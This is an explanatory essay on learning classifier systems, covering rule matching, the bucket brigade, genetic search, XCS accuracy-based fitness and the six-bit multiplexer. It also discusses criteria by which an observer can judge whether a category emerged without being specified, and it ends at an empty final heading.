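# Emergent categories in learning classifier systems, and how an observer can verify them

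## How a learning classifier system works

A learning classifier system is a computer program that learns IF-THEN rules from experience. It usually starts with random rules, tries them on a task, records which ones lead to reward, and makes new rules from the successful ones using a search modelled on biological evolution. Researchers also call each rule a classifier, because its IF part divides situations into those that trigger the rule and those that do not. They have used such systems to guide simulated animals, control robots and analyse medical data. The early designers hoped that the systems would perform well and that the rules would come to represent categories no programmer had defined. A category here is a set of situations that the system treats as the same for some purpose.

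John Holland of the University of Michigan, better known for inventing the genetic algorithm, proposed learning classifier systems in 1976. Two years later he and Judith Reitman presented the first working version, Cognitive System Level 1 (CS-1), which learned a maze with seven locations and then learned a larger maze faster than an untrained copy did. Holland's 1980 revision became the standard system of the decade. It was complicated, and *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) recounts that researchers struggled to get the behaviour Holland had envisaged out of it, and interest waned. Interest revived after 1995, when Stewart Wilson published XCS, which judges a rule by how accurately it predicts reward rather than by how much reward it brings in. Most later extensions build on XCS. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (Shiraishi, Ishibuchi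 and Nakata, 2026) gave the first proof that a learning classifier system can approximate any continuous function on a compact domain to any desired accuracy.

### Rules, messages and matching

In the simplest systems, the program handles all information as messages, which are strings of 0s and 1s of fixed length. A message may describe current sensory input or come from one of the program's own rules. The IF part of a rule, called its condition, is a string of the same length made up of 0s, 1s and #s. A condition matches a message when each 0 and 1 in the condition is the same as the message's bit in that position. The # means "don't care" and matches either bit. Booker (1988), in *Classifier Systems that Learn Internal World Models*, calls such a condition a taxon, the biologist's word for a named group of organisms.

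*Adaptive computing system capable of learning and discovery*, Holland and Burks's patent for a machine built on these principles, gives an example with three-bit messages. The condition 1## matches four messages (100, 101, 110 and 111), while 1#1 matches two (101 and 111). Each additional # doubles the number of messages that a condition matches.

Some sets of messages take more than one condition to express. With three-bit messages, there are 255 non-empty sets but only 27 possible conditions. For example, no single condition matches exactly the messages whose first two bits agree. Matching them takes two rules, one with the condition 00# and one with 11#.

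A longer example from the patent shows how a condition can describe a kind of object. Each message has sixteen bits. The leftmost is 1 if the message comes from the senses, the next twelve record whether an object has each of twelve properties, and the last three give its position. The condition 1111000######100 picks out objects that have the first three properties, lack the next three, and lie to the left of centre but not next to the system. The six #s leave the remaining properties open, so the condition covers 64 messages. Holland and Burks wrote this condition by hand, but in a learning system a grouping like this would have to arise without anyone writing it.

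The THEN part of a rule gives the message that the rule produces. A # in this part instead copies the corresponding bit from the matching message, so a rule can pass some information through unchanged while altering the rest. A rule can have several conditions, each of which needs its own match, and a minus sign in front of a condition negates it. Designers often reserve a few bits as a tag, which directs a message to certain rules. The leftmost bit in the sixteen-bit example is a tag.

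Current systems often work with real numbers, using conditions that give an interval for each input variable. An interval that spans a variable's whole range matches any value, as # does. Researchers are still trying new forms of conditions. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) describes rules whose boundaries can be sharp or gradual, as determined by the learning process.

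### The execution cycle

The program keeps its current messages in a short-term store, the message list. Booker describes the basic cycle in six steps:

1. The system puts the messages from its senses on the message list.
2. It compares every message with every condition and holds a competition among the rules that match.
3. Each winning rule produces one message for a new list.
4. The new list replaces the old one.
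5. The system converts messages on the list into actions, where they call for any.
6. The cycle starts again.

Several rules can win at once, so the system can respond to different aspects of a situation in parallel. If no rule matches, many systems create one by copying the unrecognised message into a new condition and changing a few of its bits to #s.

The new list replaces the old one, so a message lasts for only one cycle. Information about something that has gone out of view survives only if a rule posts a message that carries it forward. Rules can also form chains, in which one rule's message satisfies a condition of the next. Holland and Burks expected this to be the normal case, with long, branching chains between an input and the resulting action. Forrest and Miller (1989), in *Emergent Behaviors of Classifier Systems*, contrast this chaining with a stimulus-response system, which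 maps inputs to outputs with no intermediate representation.

Much of the later work in the field used stimulus-response systems. Wilson left the message list out of his 1985 ANIMAT system. *Fuzzy-UCS Revisited* (Shiraishi, Hayamizu and Hashiyama, 2023) sets out a typical modern design step by step. The program collects the rules that match the current input, combines their votes to choose an answer, and keeps no internal messages between inputs. Such a system has fewer places to hold categories than Holland's did.

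### Sharing out the reward

When rules act in a long chain, reward arrives at the end, but some of the early steps deserve credit for making the last one possible. Arthur Samuel met this problem in the 1950s with a program that learned to play draughts. CS-1 kept a record of every rule that had acted since the previous reward and adjusted them all together. The standard system replaced the record with the bucket brigade, named after the lines of people who passed buckets of water to a fire.

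Every rule has a strength, a number that records its past usefulness. When a rule matches, the system computes a bid for it, a small fraction of its strength, with more specific conditions earning larger bids. In the version that Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes, the highest bidders win; Booker's account has the system draw the winners at random, with the odds depending on the bids. The system then subtracts each winner's bid from its strength and gives the amount to the rules whose messages made the winner match, in equal shares if there are several. For any active rule:

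new strength = old strength − bid + payments from later rules + reward

A simulated animal might have two coupled rules. Rule A is "IF food is to the left, THEN turn left and post message m." Rule B is "IF food is straight ahead and m is on the list, THEN step forward." Reaching the food brings a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength.

In the first cycle rule A wins and its strength drops to 90. Its input came from the senses, so no other rule collects the 10. In the next cycle rule B wins and pays 10 to rule A, which returns to 100. Rule B drops to 90, and the reward lifts it to 140. If the animal meets the same situation again and again, the strengths develop like this:

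| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| After one run | 100 | 140 |
| After two runs | 104 | 176 |
| After three runs | 111.2 | 208.4 |

Rule A gains only from the second run onwards, when rule B has become stronger and makes a larger bid. With enough repetitions, both strengths approach 500, where each rule gives up 50 and receives 50. A bid thus becomes a prediction of what the rule will receive, as Booker points out, although the system never stores the history of a run.

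Holland also considered whether a third rule could get payments from rule B by posting message m without turning the animal. Food is then not straight ahead, so rule B does not match and the third rule receives no payment. The third rule loses a tenth of its strength each time it wins, and after seven such wins it has less than half of its original strength. A rule in the middle of a chain therefore has to bring about the situation that the next rule needs.

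Learning without a record is slow because credit moves back only one step per repetition. A rule that acts n steps before the reward therefore needs roughly n repetitions before it benefits. To speed this up, Holland proposed a general rule that stays active throughout an activity. In his example, a plan for going home, the details vary with where the car is and which errands remain, but one "going home" rule stays active from start to finish. That rule gains strength on arrival, and the next time the plan starts, it passes some of that gain to the rule that began the plan.

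A rule's strength measures only its usefulness, so a rule can be strong either because its condition captures a real regularity in the environment or because it happens to match at the right moments.

### How new rules appear and old ones go

The bucket brigade can only rank existing rules. A genetic algorithm creates new ones, treating a rule's symbols as its genes and its strength as its fitness. The system first lets the rules run long enough for their strengths to settle (CS-1 waited for ten rewards between rounds). It then picks two parents, favouring strong rules, copies them, cuts both copies at the same random point and swaps the pieces. Occasionally it changes a single symbol at random. The parents remain in the population, and the two children replace weak rules.

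Cutting the conditions 11#0# and 1#011 after the third symbol and swapping the ends produces the children 11#11 and 1#00#. The second child matches 10000, 10001, 11000 and 11001, a grouping that neither parent had and nobody chose. Whether it lasts depends on the strength it gains.

This works because almost any collection of classifiers is a legal program, as Forrest and Miller point out, whereas one misplaced character can break a program in an ordinary programming language. They also note that the order of the rules does not determine their effect, so the search can cut and splice freely.

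Because the population has a fixed size, each new rule replaces an existing one, so the rules compete for places. Booker's rule of thumb for choosing the size is to estimate how many rules or concepts the task requires, then multiply by the number of classifiers a genetic algorithm would need to discover any one of them in isolation. In practice, a small problem took a few hundred rules.

A plain genetic algorithm tends to fill the population with copies of the single best rule, but most tasks need many different rules at once. CS-1 addressed this by running a separate search for each of its two possible actions. Later systems used more flexible remedies. Booker allowed only rules that match the same input to become parents together, which avoids mixing conditions that concern different aspects of the problem. Splitting reward among the rules that are active together also helps, since each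 rule earns less when many are active. Rarely used rules are still at risk if the system deletes rules too quickly, because a correct rule about an uncommon danger can disappear before the danger recurs.

Holland and Burks allowed the first rules to be purely random but preferred to include some that a programmer had written as educated guesses. A neat category in a population that began this way may therefore be one of the programmer's guesses that survived.

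### Michigan and Pittsburgh systems

Holland's, Booker's and Wilson's systems all evolve individual rules, and the whole population is the solution. Researchers call this the Michigan style, after Holland's university. The rules compete with one another for places in the population, but they must cover the task together. The Pittsburgh style, which dates from Smith's work in 1980, evolves complete rule sets. The search compares and recombines whole sets, so a mediocre rule can survive if it belongs to a good set.

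Both the Michigan and Pittsburgh styles are in use in 2026. XCSF, the most widely studied Michigan system for predicting numbers, adjusts its rules after every training example. SupRB, a recent Pittsburgh system, alternates between an evolutionary search for rules and fitting their predictions to the whole dataset.

### Reading a learned population

Anyone who knows the notation can read a single rule, which is a large part of the appeal of learning classifier systems. An applied study in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) makes the usual argument that the model is highly interpretable because each prediction can be traced to the specific rules that produced it.

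The argument is strongest when one rule decides the outcome, but often no single rule does. XCSF outputs an average of the predictions of all the rules that match an input, weighted by their fitness. Suppose three rules match and predict 10, 20 and 40, with fitness values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The output is 19, which none of the three predicts. An observer can list the rules responsible, but no single rule explains the answer. Large rule populations make this worse. In the main experiments of Shiraishi and colleagues in 2026, the XCSF populations averaged between 1,953 and 4,170 rules before pruning. According to *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025), a rule base with only hundreds of rules is in effect a black box.

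Pruning would shorten the list, but emergent concepts can be hard to recognise even in a short one. Forrest and Miller warned of this because they expected any such concept to be spread over several rules, with each rule possibly belonging to several concepts. For example, the rule 00# matches when the first two bits are both 0, and the rule 11# matches when they are both 1. If both rules post the same message, the rest of the system responds to "the first two bits agree", a category that appears in neither condition.

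## What would count as a category that nobody specified

In 1986 Holland published *Induction* with the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Richard Nisbett and the philosopher Paul Thagard. The book is about how people, animals and machines learn from experience. The four wanted systems in which categories emerge by induction, without a programmer building them in. Richard Belew and Stephanie Forrest quoted that demand in a 1988 article on learning and programming in classifier systems. To check whether a system meets it, an observer first needs to know what "emerge" requires.

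According to Muruzabal's *Inference in Classifier Systems* (1993), a knowledge structure emerges when nobody explicitly tells the system how to build it. This definition excludes rules a programmer wrote by hand, but it includes conditions produced by random mutation, most of which are useless. It also includes categories that a designer steers the system towards without describing them, by choosing its sensors or what earns reward.

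### A group of rules that works as one

Forrest and Miller set a stricter standard in their 1989 report, a version of which appeared in *Physica D* in 1990. They imagine a group of rules that evolves to implement a system's understanding of "cooperation". If the group functions as a unit with respect to the rest of the system, the concept operates at a higher level than the individual rules. The system would show emergent computation only if other such concepts also evolved and the system used them in its reasoning.

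Suppose a program trades repeatedly with various partners, and each sensory message describes one partner's record. One rule matches if the partner has repaid a loan, another if the partner has shared information, and a third if the partner has passed up a chance to cheat. All three post the same message, m. Other rules respond to m by lending money, sharing information or offering another trade. The lending rule therefore treats all three kinds of cooperative partner alike.

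The lending rule in this version responds to m and never directly to the senses. Forrest and Miller also ask for this separation, reserving the word "symbol" for representations somewhat removed from the sensory interface. They also want the system to have procedures for manipulating its symbols.

A learning system will keep such an arrangement only if it has some advantage over rules that go straight from input to output. Forrest and Miller expect the advantage to be economy, because any realistic problem has more input-output pairs than the system has room for. In the trading program, the saving depends heavily on size. Three signs of cooperation and three responses would need nine direct rules, or six using m. Twenty signs and ten responses would need 200 direct rules, or 30 using m. But going through m takes an extra cycle, and the bucket brigade needs extra repetitions to carry credit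 back to the rules that post m. A population with room for several hundred rules therefore has little pressure to form the concept in the small case. Lane (1992), in *Artificial Worlds and Economics*, makes a similar point about a task with 256 possible inputs, where a larger population reduces the incentive to categorise compactly.

The concept also has to be stable. Inputs vary and the learning algorithms involve chance, so a grouping that forms on one set of data could disappear on the next.

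Forrest and Miller knew of no learning classifier system that met these standards. They wrote that none demonstrably manipulated high-level symbols "in any but the most artificial situations". Rick Riolo had studied the question in the most detail, using environments with a finite set of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and rewards in some states.

Muruzabal was more positive four years later. He credited Riolo's experiments with showing that structure can emerge, and reported that researchers had seen both chains of rules and default hierarchies (general rules with more specific exceptions), "although not overwhelmingly". Whether these structures formed and lasted depended on parameter settings whose effects researchers only partly understood, and even under the best conditions the structures could take too long to form. The two assessments are compatible because a chain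 of rules can lead an animal to food without any message in the chain representing a concept.

### Categories as parts of a model

In the trading example, "cooperation" is an observer's word for whatever m covers. A more exact definition does not need such words. *Induction* treats a learner's knowledge as a model of its environment, and a category is then a single state of the model that corresponds to several states of the environment.

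Let T(s) be the state of the world that follows state s. The model has its own states and its own rule of succession, T′. A map H assigns a model state to every world state. The model is exact if, for every world state s,

H(T(s)) = T′(H(s))

Suppose H assigns a model state to each world state. We can apply H after the world takes one step, or apply H first and then run the model for one step. If the two results always agree, H is a homomorphism, a map that preserves the structure of what it simplifies. A category is a set of world states to which H assigns the same model state.

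The definition depends on H being allowed to merge states. The Bactra Review's *Emergence*, a discussion of Holland's 1998 book of that name, reconstructs the book's notion of a model using an invertible map, which pairs each element of the model with exactly one element of the thing modelled. Such a model is a relabelled copy. It can be useful, but it contains no categories because it never merges two elements into one.

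The simulated animal that looks for food is a small example, this time in a world with four states. The animal always turns towards the food and then steps onto it, and the next piece always appears on its left. The codes in the second column are the messages its senses would produce.

| World state s | Code | Next state T(s) | Model state H(s) | H(T(s)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food to the left | 00 | Food ahead | SIDE | AHEAD |
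| Food to the right | 01 | Food ahead | SIDE | AHEAD |
| Food ahead | 10 | Eating | AHEAD | EATING |
| Eating | 11 | Food to the left | EATING | SIDE |

The model has three states. T′ leads from SIDE to AHEAD, from AHEAD to EATING, and from EATING back to SIDE. The equation holds in every row, so "food to one side" is a legitimate category in this world.

Four states can form six pairs, and only the merger of left and right passes. Merging "food to the left" with "food ahead" fails, for example, because the merged state would have to lead to itself in the first case and to EATING in the second.

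However, a category can satisfy the equation without being useful. If H merges all four states, for example, the model has a single state that always leads to itself. To exclude this case, H must also keep apart states that differ in something that matters to the learner, such as whether it is eating.

The example also assumes that the animal turns toward the food. If the animal still has to choose which way to turn, the next state also depends on the action, and the equation has to hold for each action separately. Turning left brings food on the left straight ahead, but it puts food on the right behind the animal. The animal therefore can't use SIDE to choose which way to turn, though SIDE is still a good category for predicting when the next meal will come.

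When transitions are random, an exact model can merge two states only if both have the same probability of leading to each model state. The essay *I figured out how to engineer emergence* describes the board game Snakes and Ladders as a system with 100 states, where a die roll picks one of six equally likely next states. The squares at the foot and top of a ladder meet the condition, because a counter that lands on the foot moves to the top at once, so the two squares have the same future. *Induction* also allows a map that tolerates errors.

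The codes in the table make SIDE easy to learn, because the single condition 0# covers it. If the designer had given left and right the codes 00 and 11, the system would need two rules that post the same message. The regularity in the world is the same in both cases, but in the first the designer has partly specified the category by giving left and right codes that both start with 0.

### What the observer contributes

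The map H in the table exists whether or not the animal's rules use it. An observer could work it out with pencil and paper and then mistakenly attribute it to a population of rules that handles left and right entirely separately. Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated creatures and observe their behavior, faced the same difficulty with emergence in general. Their proposals differ in how much they rely on the observer's judgment.

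In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test for emergence modelled on Turing's test for intelligence. It has three conditions. First, a designer has built the system by describing local interactions in one language. Second, an observer who fully knows the design describes the running system's behaviour in another language. Third, the link between the local interactions and the behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

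Ronald and colleagues tried the test on published cases. Simulated birds that follow three simple steering rules will part around an obstacle and rejoin, and this counted as emergent when Craig Reynolds reported it in 1987. They suggested that by 1999 it arguably no longer did, because computer graphics had made the technique familiar. A robot that follows walls failed the test. Its designer, Luc Steels, had given it one behaviour for avoiding obstacles and one for seeking walls, and he called wall following emergent because the robot neither senses nor uses the category "equidistance to the wall". Ronald and colleagues replied that anyone who knows the two behaviours can readily deduce wall following from them.

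In the trading program, the design language describes bit strings, bids and payments, while the observer's language describes partners who can be trusted. The cooperation group would probably pass the test at first. After an afternoon spent tracing m through the rules, an observer would no longer find it surprising, although the program had not changed. Ronald and colleagues also concede that people are easy to surprise. They look at how long the surprise lasts and how hard the observer has to work to connect the two descriptions, and Ronald and Sipper (2001) kept this answer in a later version.

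Readable rules are one of the attractions of learning classifier systems, and they need not disqualify a category from counting as emergent. The designer chooses the sensors, the reward and the learning algorithm, but does not write the final rules. An observer may understand every rule in the cooperation group without being able to say why that group evolved from a random start. Lasting surprise about this is some evidence that nobody specified the category, but not that the group is a category, because a meaningless tangle of rules can be just as surprising.

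Lane defines an emergent property without appealing to emotion. An observer can describe it without mentioning particular components, it lasts much longer than the interactions beneath it, and it cannot be explained by adding up the built-in properties of the parts. In a footnote, Lane makes the last condition more precise by requiring that no argument substantially shorter than running the model will produce the result. He acknowledges that in practice the modeller can only assert this. Someone cleverer may later find such an argument.

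Peter Cariani's approach, which he calls emergence relative to a model, replaces surprise with failed prediction. Soler-Adillon's *The Open, the Closed and the Emergent* stresses that the observer must first define the system's states and the transitions between them, then use this model to predict what the system will do, and then look for behaviour that departs from the predictions. Ronald and colleagues likewise remark that a researcher who takes this view would want to document her expectations beforehand, which makes it harder to claim surprise in hindsight.

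If an observer of the trading program predicts loans from repayments alone, the predictions may go wrong when the program starts lending to partners who have shared information but have never borrowed. The novelty is combinatoric if "has repaid or has shared information" restores the predictions and both facts were already in the observer's model. It is creative if the observer has to start recording something new. In *L’émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux*, Cariani (1997) compares combinatoric novelty to new strings of existing letters and creative novelty to new letters in the alphabet. Each new independent observable adds one dimension to the observer's model.

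An observer with a complete printout of the program would never need a new symbol to describe the categories it learns. A condition of sixteen symbols has 3^16, or about 43 million, possible forms, and all of them were possible before learning began. Cariani (2009) argues in *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines* that pure computation can recombine its symbols but cannot create new basic ones by itself, unless some of its states or processes are hidden from the observer. His thesis, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions*, contrasts ordinary adaptive programs with devices that construct their own sensors, which a classifier system with fixed sensors does not do.

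On the strictest reading, no category in an ordinary classifier system could be creative for someone who can inspect everything. The 1986 demand is weaker, because a category that nobody specified can still be one of the millions of combinations that the notation allows, as long as no one picked it out. Cariani's account does show that whether a category counts as creative depends on what the observer can see. Someone who sees only the loans may need a new observable, while someone who also sees the message list needs none, so any report of emergence should state what the observer could see.

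*Emergence in artificial life* (2021) sets a different requirement, counting a property as emergent only if describing it takes more than one scale. Traffic on an almost empty road doesn't qualify, because the behaviour of individual drivers describes it completely. If the trading program had evolved nine direct rules, describing each rule would also describe the program completely, and "cooperation" would be a convenient label for nine separate rules. Once the rules communicate through m, an observer can no longer tell from the lending rule's condition which partners will get a loan, because that depends on what the group of rules covers jointly.

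The physicist James Crutchfield comes closest to what Forrest and Miller were looking for. In *The Calculi of Emergence* (1994), he distinguishes patterns that an observer identifies from patterns that the system itself uses, and calls the latter intrinsic emergence. A particle that wanders at random while avoiding its own path traces a fractal, a shape that looks similar at every scale, but only the observer uses that pattern. In an efficient market, by contrast, prices arise from the traders' collective behaviour, and the traders use those prices to decide what to buy and produce.

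The cooperation group qualifies if lending, sharing and trading all depend on m. Whether it qualifies does not change as observers learn more. Crutchfield points out that scientists once denied that there were patterns in the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that forms spiral waves, and that the reaction did not change once they recognised them.

One objection is that somebody outside the system still has to decide whether it uses the pattern. Crutchfield grants that a designer may have to infer an agent's model from its behaviour, since the model may not exist as an explicit picture of the world. But a claim about use has testable consequences that a claim about resemblance lacks. If the lending rule depends on m, blocking m should stop the loans, whatever anyone calls m.

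A more serious difficulty is that a system can use something that is not a category. Rule strengths, for example, arise from many payments between rules, much as prices do, and the system uses them to decide which rules win. They fit Crutchfield's description well, but a rule's strength is a number and does not group situations together. The criterion of use must therefore be combined with the map H, to establish which situations the supposed category merges.

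Stimulus-response systems are the hard case because they can have categories in their behaviour without having the symbols that Forrest and Miller described. If two rules have different conditions and the same action, the system treats the two sets of situations alike, so together they form a category in the ordinary sense. But no other rule responds to that grouping.

### Questions for a suspected category

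A researcher who suspects that a population contains a category that nobody specified can turn these ideas into a list of questions. The first two are about where the category came from and what it covers, and the rest are about its role in the system and the evidence for it.

1. *Did the designer or the reward specify it?* Designers can supply a category through the sensor codes, the tags or the rules that they put in at the start. Reward can supply one too. A program that earns points for sorting mushrooms into edible and poisonous has learned its trainer's distinction, however ingenious its rules. In the four-state world, reward comes only with eating, so nothing in the reward picks out "food to one side". No category is entirely independent of reward, since, as Lane notes, the categories that help a system obtain reward are the ones that persist. What matters is whether the reward already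 draws the same boundary.

2. *Which situations does it cover?* The answer has to include situations that the system has not met in training. Partners who repay loans may also be the rich ones, and only a poor partner who repays, or a rich one who defaults, will show which of the two m tracks. The answer may also go out of date. Lane observes that new rules keep joining and competing with the old ones, so the set of situations that a group of rules recognises can shift.

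3. *Does the rest of the system use it?* A category can be at work without having a name. When its meaning is spread over a general rule and its exceptions, Lane points out, there may be no way to refer to it inside the system. A shared tag can supply a name and allow one category to link to another. The absence of a tag therefore does not show that a category is absent, but a grouping to which no other rule can refer is of little use in a longer chain of reasoning.

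4. *Does it persist?* Any required length of time is somewhat arbitrary, and a negative result may only mean that the run was too short. Persistence of the category also differs from persistence of its rules. The genetic algorithm might replace all three rules that post m, one after another, while m goes on covering the same partners. Lane doubts for this reason that researchers can detect every innovation by tracking how long individual components survive, as Mark Bedau and Norman Packard had proposed in 1992.

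5. *Could someone without the answer key find it?* Crutchfield compares an observer to a receiver who already holds the codebook, so that any signal missing from the book looks like noise. In his view, scientists who study pattern formation mostly guess the patterns and then verify them. Lane calls the properties that a modeller looks for because of a real-world counterpart "expected", and finds unexpected ones much harder to spot, since someone has to pore over the output and invent words for what it contains. One partial remedy is to prefer the description that minimises its own length plus its errors. That does not remove the observer, because the length depends on the language of the description, and "cooperative partner" is short only in a language that has the phrase. An analyst who has the rules and messages but has not heard what the designer hopes to find, and who still arrives at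 the same grouping, provides better evidence than the designer can.

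## Categories in the conditions of single rules

The simplest place to look for a learned category is the condition of a single rule. For example, a rule with the condition 000### treats all six-bit inputs that begin with three 0s alike. If the condition evolved, the system produced this category itself. An observer still needs to know why the rule came to ignore the last three bits and no others.

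The early systems encouraged general conditions in several ways. CS-1 deleted old rules, and a rule's age halved each time the system acted on it. As Bull explains, a specific rule matched fewer inputs than an equally reliable general one, so it aged faster and was more likely to be deleted. The rewards of an overly general rule varied from input to input, and CS-1 sharply cut the fitness of any rule whose predicted reward exceeded the actual one. Holland's 1980 revision based fitness on strength, which reflects average income, and so weakened the pressure for consistency. Bull thinks this was perhaps the most significant change between the two designs. Wilson's ANIMAT created general conditions directly, with an operator that put a # wherever two parents differed. For example, the parents 000101 and 000110 would produce 0001##.

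### The six-bit multiplexer

Wilson's 1987 paper on the animat problem (an animat is a simulated animal) describes a program, BOOLE, that had to learn a concept with several separate cases, with reward as its only feedback. One of its tasks was the six-bit multiplexer, a puzzle borrowed from electronics that is still a standard test in the field. The first two bits form an address, a binary number from 0 to 3, that selects which of the other four bits is the right answer. In 101010, for example, the address is 10, or 2 in decimal. The other four bits are 1010, and bit 2, counting from 0, is a 1, so the answer is 1.

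The inputs whose correct answer is 1 fall into four cases joined by "or", which makes the concept disjunctive, and they share no single feature. Eight rules can solve the whole problem. In the table, the digit after the colon is the rule's answer.

| Address | Rule if the selected bit is 0 | Rule if the selected bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000###:0 | 001###:1 |
| 01 | 01#0##:0 | 01#1##:1 |
| 10 | 10##0#:0 | 10##1#:1 |
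| 11 | 11###0:0 | 11###1:1 |

Each condition fixes three bits and leaves three open, so it covers 2³ = 8 inputs. The eight conditions do not overlap, so together they cover all 64 inputs.

BOOLE had no message list. It rewarded the matching rules that agreed with its answer and reduced the strength of those that had favoured the other answer. New rules took part of their parents' strength. Bull argued in 2005 that taking strength from parents can favour general rules, because they match more often and regain the lost strength sooner. Wilson also experimented with giving larger rewards to rules with more #s. BOOLE learned the six-bit problem and an 11-bit version with three address bits, although nothing in its input marked which bits were the address.

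In 1991 Frey and Slate, using a variant of BOOLE to recognise letters, struggled to find the right balance of taxes and bonuses. They found good settings more easily after they switched to judging rules by how often they were correct.

### How XCS scores a rule

When fitness depends on the reward a rule receives, an unreliable rule can have higher fitness than a reliable one. The rule 00####:0 is right when the first data bit is 0, which is half the time. If the reward is 1,000 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rule receives 500 on average. A perfectly reliable rule receives only 400 in a part of the task where that is the reward for a right answer. Wilson's XCS avoids this problem by recording each rule's predicted reward and prediction error separately.

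For each input, XCS collects the matching rules. It estimates the reward for each possible action from the fitness-weighted average prediction of the rules that propose it. It then chooses an action, usually picking the best one on half of the trials and a random one on the rest. The matching rules that proposed the chosen action form the action set. When the reward R arrives, XCS updates every rule in that set:

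- error: ε ← ε + β(|R − p| − ε)
- prediction: p ← p + β(R − p)
- accuracy: κ = 1 if ε < ε₀, and otherwise κ = α(ε₀/ε)^ν
- relative accuracy: κ′ = κ divided by the sum of κ over the action set
- fitness: F ← F + β(κ′ − F)

Here β is the learning rate, often 0.2, and ε₀ is the error above which XCS lowers a rule's accuracy. The constants α and ν determine how steeply accuracy falls above ε₀. For a new rule's first few updates, fitness is the average of its κ′ values so far. When reward is delayed, XCS updates the previous action set using the highest prediction at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor.

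Suppose ε₀ is 10, α is 0.1 and ν is 5, and that 000###:0 and 00####:0 are in the same action set. The first rule always receives a reward of 1,000, so its error goes to 0 and its accuracy is 1. The second has a prediction and an error both near 500. Its accuracy is 0.1 × (10/500)⁵, or about 3 in 10 billion, so nearly all the fitness goes to the first rule. Even an error of 20, on a scale of 1,000, would reduce accuracy to about 0.003.

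The size of a rule's predicted reward does not affect its fitness. The rule 000###:1 is always wrong, but it correctly predicts that it will receive no reward, so its accuracy is also 1 and XCS keeps it. The complete map for the six-bit multiplexer has 16 rules, which are the eight in the table and eight more with the same conditions and the opposite answers. A system that bred the rules with the highest rewards would lose the second eight. UCS, a descendant of XCS that is given the right answers during training, keeps only the first eight and learned faster than XCS on several standard tests. The full map gave XCS an advantage in some tasks that change over time.

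### Why general rules take over

Wilson's generalization hypothesis is that XCS favours #s because general rules get more chances to breed. Accuracy alone does not favour them, since 000000:0 is exactly as accurate as 000###:0. XCS picks parents from within an action set but deletes rules from the whole population. The rule 000###:0 can enter an action set on eight inputs, 0000##:0 on four and 000000:0 on only one. When the more general rule is equally fit, it breeds more often and gradually displaces the others. Generalization stops at 000###:0 because 00####:0, although it matches 16 inputs, has almost no fitness. Many later versions speed up generalization by letting an accurate, experienced rule absorb any more specific rule that it covers.

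Butz and colleagues put the hypothesis into mathematical form in 2004. Let s be the share of positions in the population's conditions that hold a 0 or a 1. In a random population, a fixed position matches a random input half the time, while a # always matches. Among the rules in an action set, the share of fixed positions is therefore

(s/2) / (s/2 + 1 − s) = s / (2 − s)

If half of all positions in the population are fixed, only a third are fixed in an action set, so parents, which are chosen from action sets, are more general than the population. Mutation pulls the proportion towards two thirds, because two of the three symbols fix a position. An equation combining these two effects predicted well how general populations became in several simple cases.

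One of those cases was a random Boolean function, which contains no regularity for a condition to capture. With a mutation rate of 4%, the equation predicts that the population settles with only about 8% of its positions fixed rather than #. Breeding within action sets produces #s even when there is nothing to learn, so a condition full of #s is evidence of a category only if the rule is also accurate over enough inputs to rule out luck.

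In 1997 Tim Kovacs extended Wilson's argument to whole populations. His optimality hypothesis is that XCS can evolve a complete, accurate and maximally general description of a problem. "Complete" means that the rules cover every combination of input and action. The six-bit multiplexer has 128 such combinations, and the 16 rules cover eight each. The 11-bit version has 4,096, and 32 rules cover 128 each. A running population also contains new rules and superseded ones that have not yet been deleted, so an observer usually has to extract the compact set.

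Accuracy and generality do not determine that set uniquely. The rule 0#00##:0 is always right, covers eight inputs, and would become unreliable if any fixed bit changed to a #. It spans two addresses because, when the first bit is 0 and both data bits that could be selected are 0, the second bit makes no difference. Nine conditions for the answer 0 are accurate and as general as they can be. Four are in the table, four span two addresses, and the last is ##0000.

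Fitness sharing favours the four rules in the table. If the population held one copy of each of the nine rules, 000###:0 would average a relative accuracy of about 0.57, compared with 0.40 for 0#00##:0. This is because the spanning rule always shares its action sets with a rule from the table, while 000###:0 is sometimes the only rule in its action set. But the difference is modest, and both rules describe the multiplexer correctly. An observer who finds 0#00##:0 in a population has found a real regularity, though it is irrelevant to the usual explanation of the task.

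### Where the address is

None of the 16 rules marks the first two bits as an address. In 01#0##:0, the first two bits have the same role as the fourth, because all three must match for the rule to apply. Nothing in the rule shows that the first two bits select the fourth.

An observer can see the address by lining up the rules. The first two columns never contain a #, while each of the other four has a 0 or 1 for only one setting of the first two. XCS treats all positions alike, so it would do just as well if the designer scattered the address bits across the input, but the observer would need longer to find the pattern.

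The eight inputs covered by 01#0## are a category for the system, because one rule responds to all of them in the same way. The address is a relation between rules, and no part of XCS responds to that relation. The notation also cannot express it, since a condition can require a bit to be 0 or 1 but cannot use one bit to choose another. The system's failure to represent the address is therefore weak evidence about how well it learned.

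### How much the reward has already decided

Reward in the multiplexer task fully specifies one category, the 32 inputs whose correct answer is 1, as it did for the mushrooms sorted into edible and poisonous. Because there are only two possible answers, a missing reward also shows which answer was right.

The groups of eight are less clear-cut. The reward never indicates which bits mattered, so the system has to discover the groups through search. But it has little freedom in what it finds, because the groups are the largest blocks that 0, 1 and # can describe in which every input earns the same reward.

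Changing the rewards can move the boundaries even if the right answers stay the same. Suppose the trainer gives a reward of 1,000 for a right answer when the first bit is 0 and 500 when it is 1. The rule #01#1#:1 is always right, but its reward is now either 1,000 or 500. Its prediction therefore stays around 750 with an error near 250, and XCS treats it as unreliable. XCS groups situations in which an action earns the same reward, so its groups match the trainer's categories only if the trainer rewards every right answer equally.

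### Learning without labels

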